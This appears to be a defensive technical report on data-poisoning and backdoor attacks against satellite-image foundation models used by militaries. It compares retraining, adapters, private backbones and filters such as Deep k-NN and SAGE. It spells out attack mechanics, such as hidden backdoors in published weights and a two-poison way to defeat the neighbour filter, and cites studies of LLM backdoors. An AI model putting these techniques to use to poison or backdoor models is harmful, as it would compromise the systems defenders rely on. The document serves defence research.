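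In one variant of the attack, Huang and colleagues poisoned pictures of birds so that the network would no longer recognise a particular bird, and the network mislabelled it every time. A state could likewise try to hide its own equipment, such as a launcher, by poisoning pictures of launchers. However, the researchers altered all 5,000 bird images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

The attacker in these tests could also simulate training with the defender's own clean images. A defence organisation would normally keep its labelled images secret, and an adversary who had to use substitutes would probably do worse. Computing cost is less of an obstacle, because a state could afford the many GPUs that Goldblum and colleagues note MetaPoison needs to run efficiently.

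### Backdoors that survive full retraining

Some clean-label attacks don't use the backbone's features at all. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a faint, fixed pattern to some training images of one class and left all the labels correct. The pattern is a backdoor trigger, so a model trained on these images tends to assign that class to any other image that has the pattern.

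Yang and colleagues tested the attack on three networks pre-trained on ImageNet, retraining all the weights on about 129,000 images in 100 classes. It succeeded 82% of the time on ResNet-50, 85% on ConvNeXt-S and 79% on Swin-T, a vision transformer. Making the pattern stronger at the moment of use raised these rates to 92–98%.

This attack does not require a shared backbone, because the attacker never has to compute features. Yang and colleagues designed the pattern without a model or training images, deriving it mathematically from the assumption that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar values. The attack succeeded about as often, 84% of the time, on a ResNet-18 that they trained from scratch on the same data. Keeping the backbone private or retraining it would therefore not stop the attack.

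The attack has demanding requirements. The 520 poisoned images made up only 0.4% of the training data but 40% of the attacker's chosen class, and with 460 the success rate on the ResNet-18 fell to 59%. The attacker must also add the pattern to the image the finished model will classify, so the attack mainly threatens organisations whose image files an adversary can alter both before training and after deployment.

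### What Earth-observation users do in practice

Recent methods for adapting Earth-observation models leave most or all of the published weights unchanged. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models through Embedding Deflection* (Thoreau, Marsocci and Derksen, 2025) describes one such method, DEFLECT, designed by researchers at the French space agency and ESA. It adapts backbones trained on ordinary colour satellite images to handle more spectral bands. DEFLECT keeps the published weights fixed and adds new weights, amounting to between 0.2% and 0.9% of the backbone, to bring in information from the extra bands.

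On five datasets, the DEFLECT paper compares its method with others, including LoRA, a widely used adapter that learns small corrections to existing weights. The table gives average scores out of 100 across classification and pixel-labelling tasks.

| Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | DEFLECT | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-MAE | 55.9 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| DINO-MC | 57.2 | 45.9 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
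| Cross-Scale MAE | 53.3 | 53.2 | 58.5 | 61.2 |

DEFLECT came within three points of full fine-tuning on every backbone, so a user has little reason to retrain everything for accuracy. In each adapted layer, the new weights can change the direction in which the attention step moves the features, but not the distance. Thoreau and colleagues impose this limit to preserve what the backbone has learned, but it may also preserve collisions.

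However, training few weights doesn't guarantee that the features stay close to the published ones. On a dataset of urban areas, DEFLECT raised Scale-MAE's score from 32.1 to 52.7 by training 0.2% of the weights, which suggests that the features changed a lot. Training 5.4% of DINO-MC's weights with LoRA cut its score on marine pollution from 51.3 to 5.7. An assessor should therefore measure the change directly by running pairs of images through the public and adapted backbones and comparing how far apart each pair's features are in the two. The most useful pairs would come from different classes but have similar features in the public backbone. Even then, a crafted poison might behave differently from a natural image.

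In *Earth-Adapter*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with DINOv2, a general-purpose backbone that they adapted to label every pixel of aerial images. They froze its 304 million weights and trained 2.6 to 9.6 million new ones, which add a correction to the features as they pass through the network.

If military users adapt models in similar ways, an adversary with the public backbone will have most of the defender's feature extractor, though not an exact copy. It is unclear how well collisions made with the public backbone would persist in the adapted one. A search of preprints found no test of collision poisons against adapters, on satellite or other images, but one may exist.

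Studies of language models provide only indirect evidence. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) examines backdoors planted in the pre-trained weights. In one test on the LLaMA model, the backdoor still worked every time after adaptation with LoRA or any of three other lightweight methods, but only 14% of the time after full fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) examines poisoned fine-tuning data. It tested only LoRA but argues that full fine-tuning is unlikely to give very different results.

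The two views are compatible. Full fine-tuning can overwrite a flaw in the original weights, but both full fine-tuning and adapters can learn from poisoned data. A collision attack relies on both poisoned training data and features inherited from the backbone. Adapters therefore probably resist collisions better than a frozen backbone but less well than full fine-tuning, though without a direct test this is only an informed guess.

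### Whether retraining is worth the cost

Full fine-tuning can improve accuracy if the defender has enough labelled images. In tests by Thoreau and colleagues on datasets of 1,000 to 22,000 images, full fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone by 7.9 points on average with each of the three models. But if a defender has only a few dozen images of a launcher, a network with hundreds of millions of adjustable weights could memorise those images, including any poisons, without learning to recognise launchers elsewhere.

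Retraining can also destroy useful general features. In tests by Hu and colleagues on four sets of aerial images, the average score was 66.9 with a frozen backbone, 68.8 with Earth-Adapter and 47.7 after full fine-tuning. When they trained on one type of area or city and tested on another, the averages were 51.8, 56.2 and 21.3. This would be a serious loss for a military model, which has to work at sites its training images don't cover. Scores this low might also mean the training settings didn't suit full fine-tuning, so a defender should run the comparison on its own data.

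Adapting more of the network can make the model less accurate. When Thoreau and colleagues applied DEFLECT to every layer of Scale-MAE instead of four, its score on marine pollution fell from 50.6 to 38.7, though this was a single run. Moving the features further from the published ones may make collisions harder, but any loss of accuracy may leave more targets that are easy to poison.

Full fine-tuning may take only modestly more computing time. Hu and colleagues measured 0.80 seconds per training step for full fine-tuning and 0.71 for Earth-Adapter. Storage and delivery can matter more, because every fully fine-tuned model is a separate copy of the whole backbone. An operator may be unable to send that copy to a satellite that can receive only small updates.

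A defender should choose full fine-tuning if it performs best on images from places outside the training set, and treat the added resistance to collisions as a bonus. If a frozen backbone or an adapter performs better, full fine-tuning for security alone is hard to justify, because it would sacrifice accuracy for protection that a well-prepared attacker can often get around.

| Choice | Benefit | Remaining exposure to poisoning | Strength of evidence |
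|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | Needs few labels and keeps the general features | Collisions computed on the public weights carry over unchanged | Strong for small networks and photographs, but no direct test on Earth-observation models |
| Adapter | Can come close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning, or exceed it, with few trained weights | Probably between the other two choices, depending on how the features move | Good for accuracy, but no test of collision poisons found |
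| Full fine-tuning | Stops most collisions that don't allow for retraining, and can give the best accuracy | Multi-layer collisions, MetaPoison and backdoors can still work | Moderate: collision tests from 2018–2021 on small photographs, and a 2026 backdoor test on larger networks |

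## Decide whether a private or sovereign backbone is worth its cost

A defender who retrains a public backbone starts from features that the attacker has already seen. A private backbone keeps its features from the attacker, but building one can take anything from some extra training to a national programme.

### Four ways to obtain one

A state can train a backbone from scratch on its own imagery. Mark Munsell proposed this for the United States in an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief (2025), calling the model the National Geospatial-Intelligence Embedding Model. It would learn from all the government's geospatial holdings, including optical, infrared, radar and hyperspectral images, maps, and millions of written intelligence reports. Like AlphaEarth, it would produce 64 or more numbers for every point on Earth. It should give nearly the same features to a radar image of a T-72 tank, an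 optical image of one and a report describing one.

Munsell argues for the model on performance. Analysts could search the globe by typing a phrase from a report, or get an alert when a factory starts to emit heat. The article doesn't discuss poisoning or how to protect the model. The design might still make it harder to stage poisons, since a decoy would have to look right in radar and infrared as well as in visible light, but this is a guess about a model that Munsell has only proposed.

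A cheaper option is to download a public backbone and secretly continue its pre-training on national imagery, so that an attacker has the original weights but not the final ones. A third option is to license closed weights, such as the Google models that Vantor offers to install in closed networks, but secrecy then depends on the supplier and its other customers.

Allies could also train a backbone together without showing one another their images. Tan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Privacy-preserved Pre-training of Remote Sensing Foundation Models with Federated Mutual-guidance Learning*, describe a method for this from 2025, which they call FedSense. A central server sends the current model to the members. Each member trains it on its own images and returns only the changes to the weights, in compressed form. The server averages the members' models and starts another round. If member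 *m* has *n_m* images and its model has the weights *θ_m*, the shared model is

*Θ = Σ_m p_m θ_m*, with *p_m = n_m / Σ_j n_j*.

Tan and colleagues simulated ten institutions with between 22,000 and 181,000 images each. They report that their method performed better than earlier methods of the same kind on eight datasets and required less communication.

FedSense protects the members' images but not the model. Every member in a round receives the shared weights, so an alliance of ten has at least ten places where the weights could leak. The averaging also gives the most influence to the member with the most images, which held about a fifth of the total in the simulation. An adversary who compromised that member could do more damage than a single contributor of images could.

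The method also relies on public material during training. It pulls each member's features towards those of a public encoder trained on ImageNet photographs, and the server adjusts the shared model using public satellite images. Both steps keep the members' models from drifting apart, but they may also keep the finished features close to public ones, which would give an outsider a better surrogate. An alliance that wanted secrecy as well as privacy could use its own encoder and images instead.

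### What an attacker can do without the weights

A private backbone helps mainly by turning a white-box attacker into a black-box one. In the benchmark, bullseye polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85% in the white-box setting and 8.5% in the black-box setting. But the black-box victims were pre-trained on the same data as the attacker's network and differed only in design. The benchmark doesn't measure attacks on a published design trained on secret images, which a private backbone may well be, because copying a design that works is faster and less risky.

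Some of the best evidence on copied designs comes from the 2019 paper *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, which introduced the convex polytope attack. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained 18 surrogate networks of six designs on CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked eight frozen victim networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Six victims had the same designs as the surrogates, and two had designs the attacker had not used. The defender trained a classification head on 500 images, five of them poisons.

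Convex polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight, while feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each of them. In the later benchmark, which gave the attacker one surrogate, convex polytope had a black-box success rate of 7%. The 2019 attacker's extra surrogates probably explain much of the difference, but that attacker could also change each pixel about three times as much, if the 2019 paper's limit of 0.1 is on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

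A private backbone that differs from public ones only in its random starting weights would therefore offer limited protection. A defender would end up with such a backbone by rerunning a published training recipe, such as OlmoEarth's, and keeping the resulting weights secret.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether keeping training images secret helps defend against poisoning. They trained 12 surrogates on half of the CIFAR-10 images and attacked victim models whose training images had either partial or no overlap with that half. Even with no overlap, the poisons worked on victims whose designs were not among the surrogates. They worked better on large networks than on small ones, perhaps because large networks fit their training data more closely. The paper shows these success rates only in charts, without exact figures.

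Both halves of the data came from one collection of small photographs of the same ten kinds of object. A national archive from a state's own satellites would differ much more from public data in sensor, resolution and subject. The test shows that keeping training images secret isn't enough protection if an attacker can collect very similar ones, but it doesn't show how well poisons would transfer to a model trained on images from a sensor the attacker can't access.

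An unusual design may add some protection. When Zhu and colleagues retrained the victim models in full and matched the target at several layers, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against every victim whose design was among the surrogates. It rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose structure was less like the surrogates'. GoogLeNet also resisted the later tests by Aghakhani and colleagues. One network is weak evidence, but a state already paying to train from scratch should at least consider departing from published designs.

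### Whether separately trained models share features

If all good models learned the same features, a public model would be a good surrogate for any private one. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models become more alike as they get better at their tasks, even when their designs, training data and objectives differ.

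The main criticism is that common ways of measuring likeness can make larger models look more alike than they are. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' features for the same inputs and runs from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated models can score well above zero by chance, and that this chance score rises with the number of features. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives models with more layers more chances of a high score.

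To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that each item's features in one model face a random item's features in the other. They find the score *τ* that shuffled data rarely exceed and rescale the real score *s* as

*s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)*,

where *s_max* is the highest possible score. If *s* is 0.50, *τ* is 0.40 and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is only 0.17.

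Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, which tests whether two models place the same items nearest to each other. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between those items.

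A feature collision requires the target to be closer to the poison than the poison is to the decision boundary. That depends on distances, which a shared list of neighbours does not capture, so the finding gives some reason to expect poisons to transfer badly. But image and language models are very different, and two image models may have more in common.

The type of poison probably matters too, and a private backbone may protect less against staged scenes and unedited images than against edited files. An edited image of a lorry park has features close to the target's because of a flaw in one model, and a private model may not share that flaw. It would then place the image among other lorry parks. But if a genuine photograph of a lorry park has features like those of a launcher site in the public model, a private model may also give them similar features, for the same reasons. This is an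 inference from studies that compare models on ordinary inputs, which lie close together because they show similar things. A poisoning experiment would have to confirm it.

Researchers still disagree about what models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and measures of overall similarity differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes several competing hypotheses and proposes another, that the training procedure and objective determine what two models have in common. If this is right, a state could make its model's features less similar to those of public models by pre-training it differently, for example with contrastive learning where the popular public models use masked images.

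Copying a design may create some similarity even before training. In tests on language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA score of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Part of both scores could come from the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe. Still, the result fits the 2019 poisoning tests, in which copied designs gave the attacker an advantage.

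Existing Earth-observation models have only partly similar features. *Better Together* (van der Plas, Bakermans and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of AlphaEarth, Tessera, GeoCLIP and SatCLIP at 8,901 places. CKA scores for the six pairs ranged from 0.42 to 0.60. Chance should explain little of this similarity, because there were far more places than features. However, GeoCLIP and SatCLIP compute features from coordinates rather than images, so most of the pairs are weak evidence of how alike two image backbones would be.

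Attack experiments are consistent with the similarity scores. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks computed from the features of one image-language model carried over to another when the two models' features had very similar geometry. It cautions that nobody has proved that such similarity measures predict transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that image encoders rely on different regions of the same picture, so a change designed for one encoder may miss the regions another uses. Both papers cover evasion or similar attacks on finished models, not poisoning. They support the expectation that a truly different private backbone would block many poisoning attacks, but they don't show what share it would block.

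A defender can't get the same protection by secretly transforming the public features, for example by multiplying them by a secret invertible matrix *A*. If a poison *p* has the same features as the target *x_t*, so that *f(p) = f(x_t)*, then *Af(p) = Af(x_t)* and they still collide. If the poisons instead form a polytope around the target in feature space, the target stays inside it, because multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted averages. Shuffling the order of the features is a special case of this multiplication, so it doesn't help either.

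### How far secret training moves a public model

Continuing to train a public backbone in secret changes its features in ways the attacker can't calculate, but the changes may be small. No published poisoning test appears to cover this case, though research on evasion gives some hints.

*VEAttack* (2025) altered images to mislead the image encoders inside two large vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. The altered images rarely fooled other models. The paper suggests that heavy adaptation had moved these encoders' features far from those of standard models such as CLIP. The test does not show whether such adaptation would protect a model built on a public encoder, because it started from the adapted encoders and an attacker would start from the public one.

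*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that disturbances made with ordinary CLIP had little effect on encoders trained to resist evasion, but disturbances made with one of these hardened encoders worked better on the others. A defender who secretly hardened a public backbone might therefore block an attacker who used the ordinary version, but not one who guessed this and hardened their own copy. Keeping the method of further training secret would matter, as well as keeping the weights secret.

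An organisation that chooses this option can at least measure the result with the same image-pair comparison it would use after fine-tuning. If nearly all the pairs that were close in the public version remain close in the private one, the secret training has probably added little protection.

### Secrecy can fail

An insider could copy a backbone's weights, an intruder could steal them from a contractor, or an enemy could recover them from a captured drone. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the owner might not find out. Even if the weights stay secret, a service that returns features for submitted images can help an attacker, as the query attack by Fu and colleagues showed. Contractors and partners should therefore not be able to query a private backbone freely.

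A small calculation shows how much a possible leak matters. Let *q* be the probability that the adversary has the weights. With the CIFAR-10 rates for bullseye polytope, the expected success rate is

*0.85q + 0.085(1 − q)*.

The result is 8.5% if *q* is zero, about 16% if *q* is 10%, and about 47% if *q* is 50%. The rates won't be the same for satellite models, but whenever white-box attacks work much better than black-box ones, even a modest chance of a leak can account for much of the remaining risk.

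The case for secrecy is that it makes poisoning harder. Without the weights, the attacker has to collect or train surrogates and make poisons that work on all of them, and can't check whether they will work on the real model. The poisons may also be easier to notice, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a feature collision that has to work on several surrogates tends to leave more of the target visible. Convex polytope poisons can reduce this problem for the attacker.

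The case against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except its key. A good key is easy to replace, and few people or devices need to hold it. A private backbone's weights meet neither condition, because replacing them takes a large training run and every workstation, drone or satellite that runs the model needs a copy. Retraining the same design on the same images after a leak might not help much either, since the poisons of Zhu and colleagues often worked on networks that differed from the surrogates only in their starting weights.

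A defender should therefore design its other controls as if an adversary had the backbone, and treat any secrecy as an extra obstacle for the adversary. A private backbone is a poor reason to relax checks on where training images come from.

### When the public backbone itself is dangerous

All of this assumes that the public backbone is authentic. An attacker who tampers with the weights before the defender downloads them doesn't need to poison the defender's images.

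In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model. The attacker trains an image encoder on a task like the victim's, teaches it to respond to a faint trigger pattern, then suppresses that response before publishing the encoder. When the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, the response returns. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established why.

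The attack was tested on overhead images, with a trigger meant to make the model answer "parking lot". On RESISC, a collection of 45 scene types, the trigger had almost no effect on a ResNet-50 before fine-tuning and worked 87% of the time afterwards. In a harder test, the attacker prepared the encoder with RESISC images and the victim fine-tuned it on UC Merced, another collection with a parking-lot class. Counting only the images whose answer the trigger changed, the success rate was 87% for ResNet-50, 49% for CLIP and 40% for DINOv2.

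The effect nearly vanished when the victim's images looked very different from the attacker's. In one test, the attacker prepared the encoder with photographs of house numbers. The trigger changed 45% of answers when the victim also fine-tuned and tested on house numbers. It changed 1.07% when the same fine-tuned models classified handwritten digits, and 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwriting instead. The attack also failed when the victim's training data contained correctly labelled copies of all the images the attacker had used to plant the backdoor. When the data contained three-quarters of those images, the success rate was about 6%, and with smaller shares it varied widely from run to run.

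The attacker has to anticipate the victim's task and have images similar to the victim's. This seems feasible if the model recognises aircraft or ships in commercial satellite images, but much less so if it uses images from a classified sensor.

The defences mostly did poorly. Two detection tools each checked five fine-tuned ResNet-50 models. One flagged a single model but identified the wrong classes as suspect, and the other flagged none. Removing inactive parts of a fine-tuned network cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but it also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data to recover the accuracy raised the attack's success rate to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a tool made for CLIP models, did much better, flagging all five CLIP models and cutting the success rate to about 2% while accuracy remained at 95%.

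These results complicate the advice on retraining, because full fine-tuning can break a feature collision but activates this attack. Using an adapter may not prevent the attack either. In the one LoRA test that Jin and colleagues ran, the trigger still worked 55% of the time.

Further training in secret does not reliably remove backdoors from a tampered backbone. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that survived full fine-tuning and worked nearly every time on most of six tasks, although the attacker knew nothing about those tasks in advance. Jin and colleagues cite an older, more fragile backdoor whose success rate fell from 99% to zero when the victim retrained every layer. Continued pre-training on millions of images would change a backbone more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so it might remove more backdoors, but neither paper tested this.

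Tampered weights can also expose the defender's training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered a CLIP model so that its answers after fine-tuning would reveal whether particular images were in the training data. On ImageNet, an attacker who wrongly flagged 1% of the other images could identify 50% of the training images, compared with 19% for an unaltered model. The tampering barely changed the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

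A hostile state could use such a model to learn which pictures of its bases the defender holds, or whether poisoned data had entered the training set. It would have to choose the images in advance, query the finished model and see its confidence scores. A classifier on a closed network would be hard to query, but a commercial product or an exported system might not be.

The private options differ in how well they deal with tampering.

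| Option | What an outside attacker has | Risk from a tampered public file | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Only surrogates, unless the weights leak | None, if no public weights go into the training | Needs large amounts of imagery, computing and skilled staff |
| Continue a public backbone in secret | The starting weights | Remains | No test shows how much protection it gives |
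| License closed weights | Depends on the supplier and its other customers | Depends on how the supplier trained the model | The buyer may be unable to inspect the training |
| Pool training among allies | Depends on the least secure member | None, if the members start from their own weights and use no public encoder as a guide | More copies, and more parties who could interfere |

Even when an organisation trains a model from scratch, an insider or a compromised supplier could interfere with the process. An organisation that worries mainly about tampering can more cheaply rerun an open developer's published recipe on its own computers, which avoids the published weights file. The new weights would give little secrecy, because an attacker could run the same recipe. A simpler step is to download the file from the original developer and check its hash, which protects against an altered copy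 but not against a dishonest developer.

### What a private backbone costs

Computing time may not be the largest cost. A state can afford the computing for a model like Prithvi. Munsell's proposal would be far more expensive because it covers many sensors and millions of documents. In either case, the organisation would also have to prepare the images, hire people who can train large models, pay for failed runs and update the model as sensors change.

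The finished model may also perform worse than a public one. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) reports that even current geospatial foundation models don't consistently beat models trained on labelled data across tasks, sensors and regions. Tan and colleagues note that a single institution often lacks enough varied images to pre-train a good model. This could be a problem for a smaller state, though perhaps not for a large intelligence agency. Weaker features would probably also leave more targets easy to poison, which would offset some of the protection that secrecy provides.

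A private model also gets less outside scrutiny. Researchers could measure how badly haze and blur affect public models because they could download the models. The owner of a private backbone has to rely on its own testers to find such weaknesses, and those testers may be few and may have helped build the model.

An adversary can also poison national imagery by arranging what reconnaissance satellites record at its own bases. Analysts check images when they label them for fine-tuning, but pre-training uses millions of unlabeled images, too many to check individually. An adversary would struggle to steer a model through a small share of such a large archive, especially without knowing how the owner trains it. The owner should still record the source of its pre-training images and keep files from outside contributors separate.

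If every ministry and contractor built on the same frozen national backbone, one stolen file would turn all their fine-tuned models into white-box targets. This is perhaps the most serious drawback of having a single backbone. Using two with different designs and training data would limit the damage.

A second backbone could also improve accuracy. When van der Plas and colleagues joined the features of two or more Earth models, the combination beat the best single model on four of six tasks. In predicting land cover, AlphaEarth and Tessera scored 71.1% and 70.6% separately and 76.7% together. A defender could join a public backbone *f* to a smaller private one *g* in the same way. The squared distance between a poison and its target would then be

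*‖f(p) − f(x_t)‖² + ‖g(p) − g(x_t)‖²*.

An attacker who has only the public model can shrink the first term but can't calculate the second. The poison could still work if the head learns to rely mostly on the public features, so the defender would need to test the combination before trusting it. The combination would cost much less than replacing the public model.

### When to pay for one

The risk of feature-collision poisoning doesn't by itself justify a national backbone. A private backbone protects against this attack if it differs enough from public ones, but nobody has measured that protection on satellite images, and a leak could remove most of it. Controlling where fine-tuning images come from protects a model whether or not the adversary has the backbone, so it should be funded first.

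Security adds fairly little cost if a state already wants its own model, either for performance, as Munsell does, or because no public model handles its sensors. To secure the model, the state can avoid copying a public design exactly, keep public encoders out of the training, limit the number of copies and refuse outside queries.

A verified public backbone is usually the better choice for an organisation without such a programme. If the organisation has plenty of unlabelled imagery, continuing the backbone's training in secret may be a worthwhile experiment, provided that accuracy doesn't suffer and the features change noticeably from those of the public version. It could also train a small private model and use it only to screen incoming training data. This would require fewer copies of the model, and no operational system would be at risk if it performed poorly.

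## Screen the training data and test the finished model

A small private model could screen the images that enter a training set, but analysts already look at every image when they label it, and researchers have built filters that need no private model. Whether the screening model is worth building depends on what those checks miss.

### Why careful labelling misses these poisons

Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) planned a $700 million data-labelling competition. Better labels should make image models more accurate, but they would not remove a collision poison, because its label is already correct.

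The annotator study that Han and colleagues cite in their paper on the SAGE filter comes from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022). It used 16 sets of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs, one set per attack, with 100 poisoned images in each. Forty-eight annotators from three labelling companies each checked one set and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

The annotators caught about 92% of the poisons when the attack changed only labels, and about 89% when it changed both labels and images. When it changed only images, they missed more than 86%, compared with about 90% if they had flagged a tenth of the images at random. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images, so in image-only attacks roughly one flagged image in seven would have been a poison.

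Only five of the 16 attacks left the labels unchanged, so the 86% figure comes from about 15 people. CIFAR-10 pictures also show very little detail, and an experienced imagery analyst might notice more in a large satellite image. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to later work. However, their annotators were looking for tampering, and an analyst labelling launchers usually isn't.

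### Comparing each image with its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter that looks for images whose labels don't fit their features. It has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the feature extractor.
2. For each image, find the *k* other training images with the closest features.
3. Count the labels of those neighbours. Keep the image if its own label is the most common one or ties for first place, and otherwise remove it.
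4. Train the head on the images that remain.

In the earlier one-feature example, the lorry parks (class A) had the values 0 and 1, the launcher sites (class B) had 4 and 5, and the poison was a lorry park at 3.6. With *k* = 2, the poison's nearest neighbours are the two launcher sites, so the filter removes it. The launcher site at 4 has one neighbour from each class, and the filter keeps it because of the tie. The filter also keeps the other three clean images.

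Adding a second poison at 3.7 defeats this filter. Each poison now has the other as its nearest neighbour, so the vote on each is tied and the filter keeps both. The genuine launcher site at 4 has the two poisons as its nearest neighbours, so the filter removes that site instead.

For small classes, Peri and colleagues recommend copying images until every class is as large as the largest, and setting *k* to between one and two times that size. In the example, copying each launcher-site image once gives both classes four images. With *k* = 4, the filter catches both poisons and keeps every clean image. A military user would probably need to copy images, because a new type of launcher is likely to be the smallest class.

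In tests on CIFAR-10, Peri and colleagues' filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 convex polytope poisons. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images in the first test and 4.3% in the second. However, the researchers counted only sets of poisons that had already fooled an undefended model. The features of those poisons were probably close to the target's, which is where this filter checks for poisons.

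Han and colleagues counted every poison, and Deep k-NN found on average only 34 to 219 of 500 in their feature-collision and bullseye polytope tests. The difference in counting may explain the low figures for feature collision, which rarely worked in those tests, but it can't explain those for bullseye polytope, which succeeded in at least 95% of trials without a filter. Removing some of the poisons still cut bullseye polytope's success rate to 20% or less.

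The filter's effectiveness also depends on the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning sets with 50 images per class. Setting *k* to 10 cut the success rate of an attack with five bullseye polytope poisons from 42.5% to zero. With ten poisons, the same setting left the success rate at 26.5%, and *k* had to be raised to 22 to stop the attack almost completely. At *k* = 22, only about a third of the images the filter removed were poisons.

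Aghakhani and colleagues also found that most poisons pass the filter if they outnumber the images of the target's true class. The filter is weaker still, and copying images can't help, if the training set has no images of that class, as might be the case for a new launcher.

An older filter, which removes the images furthest from the average of their class, did much worse. With 25 poisons in the set, it discarded 40% of the data but only reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 70%.

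Checking where a flagged image came from is better than deleting it automatically. The genuine lorry parks that look most like launcher sites will also have launcher sites as neighbours, and the head needs those images to learn the difference. If a flagged image came from an open dataset, the defender may be able to get the original scene from the satellite operator and compare the pixels, which could expose an edit that no analyst would see. The comparison would not expose a staged scene, but Deep k-NN might still flag one because it uses only features and labels.

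### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

Many filters compare the training data with a reference set that the defender believes to be clean, and they can be very sensitive to a mistake in that set. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a detector caught 99.95% of backdoor poisons when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned.

SAGE uses confirmed poisons as well as clean images. The defender first trains a separate feature extractor on other data, teaching it to place images of the same class close together. A forensic expert then verifies a few images from the suspect training set. In the main tests there were 22 of these, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. For every other image *i*, the software calculates a score

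*s_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j))*.

The sums run over the verified images. *g_j* is 1 if image *j* is a poison and 0 if it is clean, sim(*i*, *j*) measures how similar the two images' features are, and *τ* controls how much the closest matches count. The filter removes an image whose score is 0.5 or more.

Suppose *τ* is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, its score is 0.83 and the filter removes it. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.7, its score is 0.27 and the filter keeps it.

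In every CIFAR-10 test of an attack without a trigger, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. After this filtering, no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials. However, each success rate comes from only 20 trials, and even zero successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

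Results were weaker on TinyImageNet, where SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons and the bullseye polytope attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10% (from six successes to two).

SAGE's hardest requirement to meet is the confirmed poisons. Most organisations won't have any, and the annotator study suggests they would struggle to find two by eye. They could instead use poisons they had made themselves for a test, but those would be aimed at other targets. SAGE works only if the confirmed poisons resemble the hidden ones, and Han and colleagues don't report a test with substitutes.

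The clean examples also need to be chosen carefully. When Han and colleagues picked them without balancing the classes, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned.

The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the filter, for example by making poisons that differ more from one another. They warn that SAGE may do worse on images unlike everyday photographs. Radar and multispectral images are unlike them, so a defender would have to train the extractor on suitable data and test it again.

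### Which extractor the filter should use

If Deep k-NN uses the same public extractor as the finished model, an adversary can run the filter too, and could test its poisons against a set of similar images and adjust them until enough passed. Aghakhani and colleagues note that attackers could design poisons with such a filter in mind, although they didn't try it. This suggests screening with an extractor that the adversary doesn't have. That is an inference, since no published test seems to compare the two options directly.

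Simply moving Deep k-NN to a private extractor could make the filter less effective. A collision poison has to match the target's features only in the extractor that the finished model uses. In the earlier example, a different extractor gave the poison a value of 1.4 instead of 3.6. Its nearest neighbours there are the lorry parks at 0 and 1, which share its label, so the filter would keep it.

A defender can detect the poison only by comparing the two extractors, because its features are close to those of launcher sites in the public extractor but close to those of lorry parks in the private one. The defender could therefore find each image's neighbours in both extractors and check the origin of the images whose neighbours change most. An adversary without the private extractor can't calculate how much a poisoned image will stand out in this comparison.

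Unpoisoned images will also have different neighbours in the two extractors, because separately trained Earth-observation models have only partly similar features. The defender would have to use images from its own sensors to measure how much difference is normal. The comparison would probably miss staged scenes whose features resemble the target's in both extractors.

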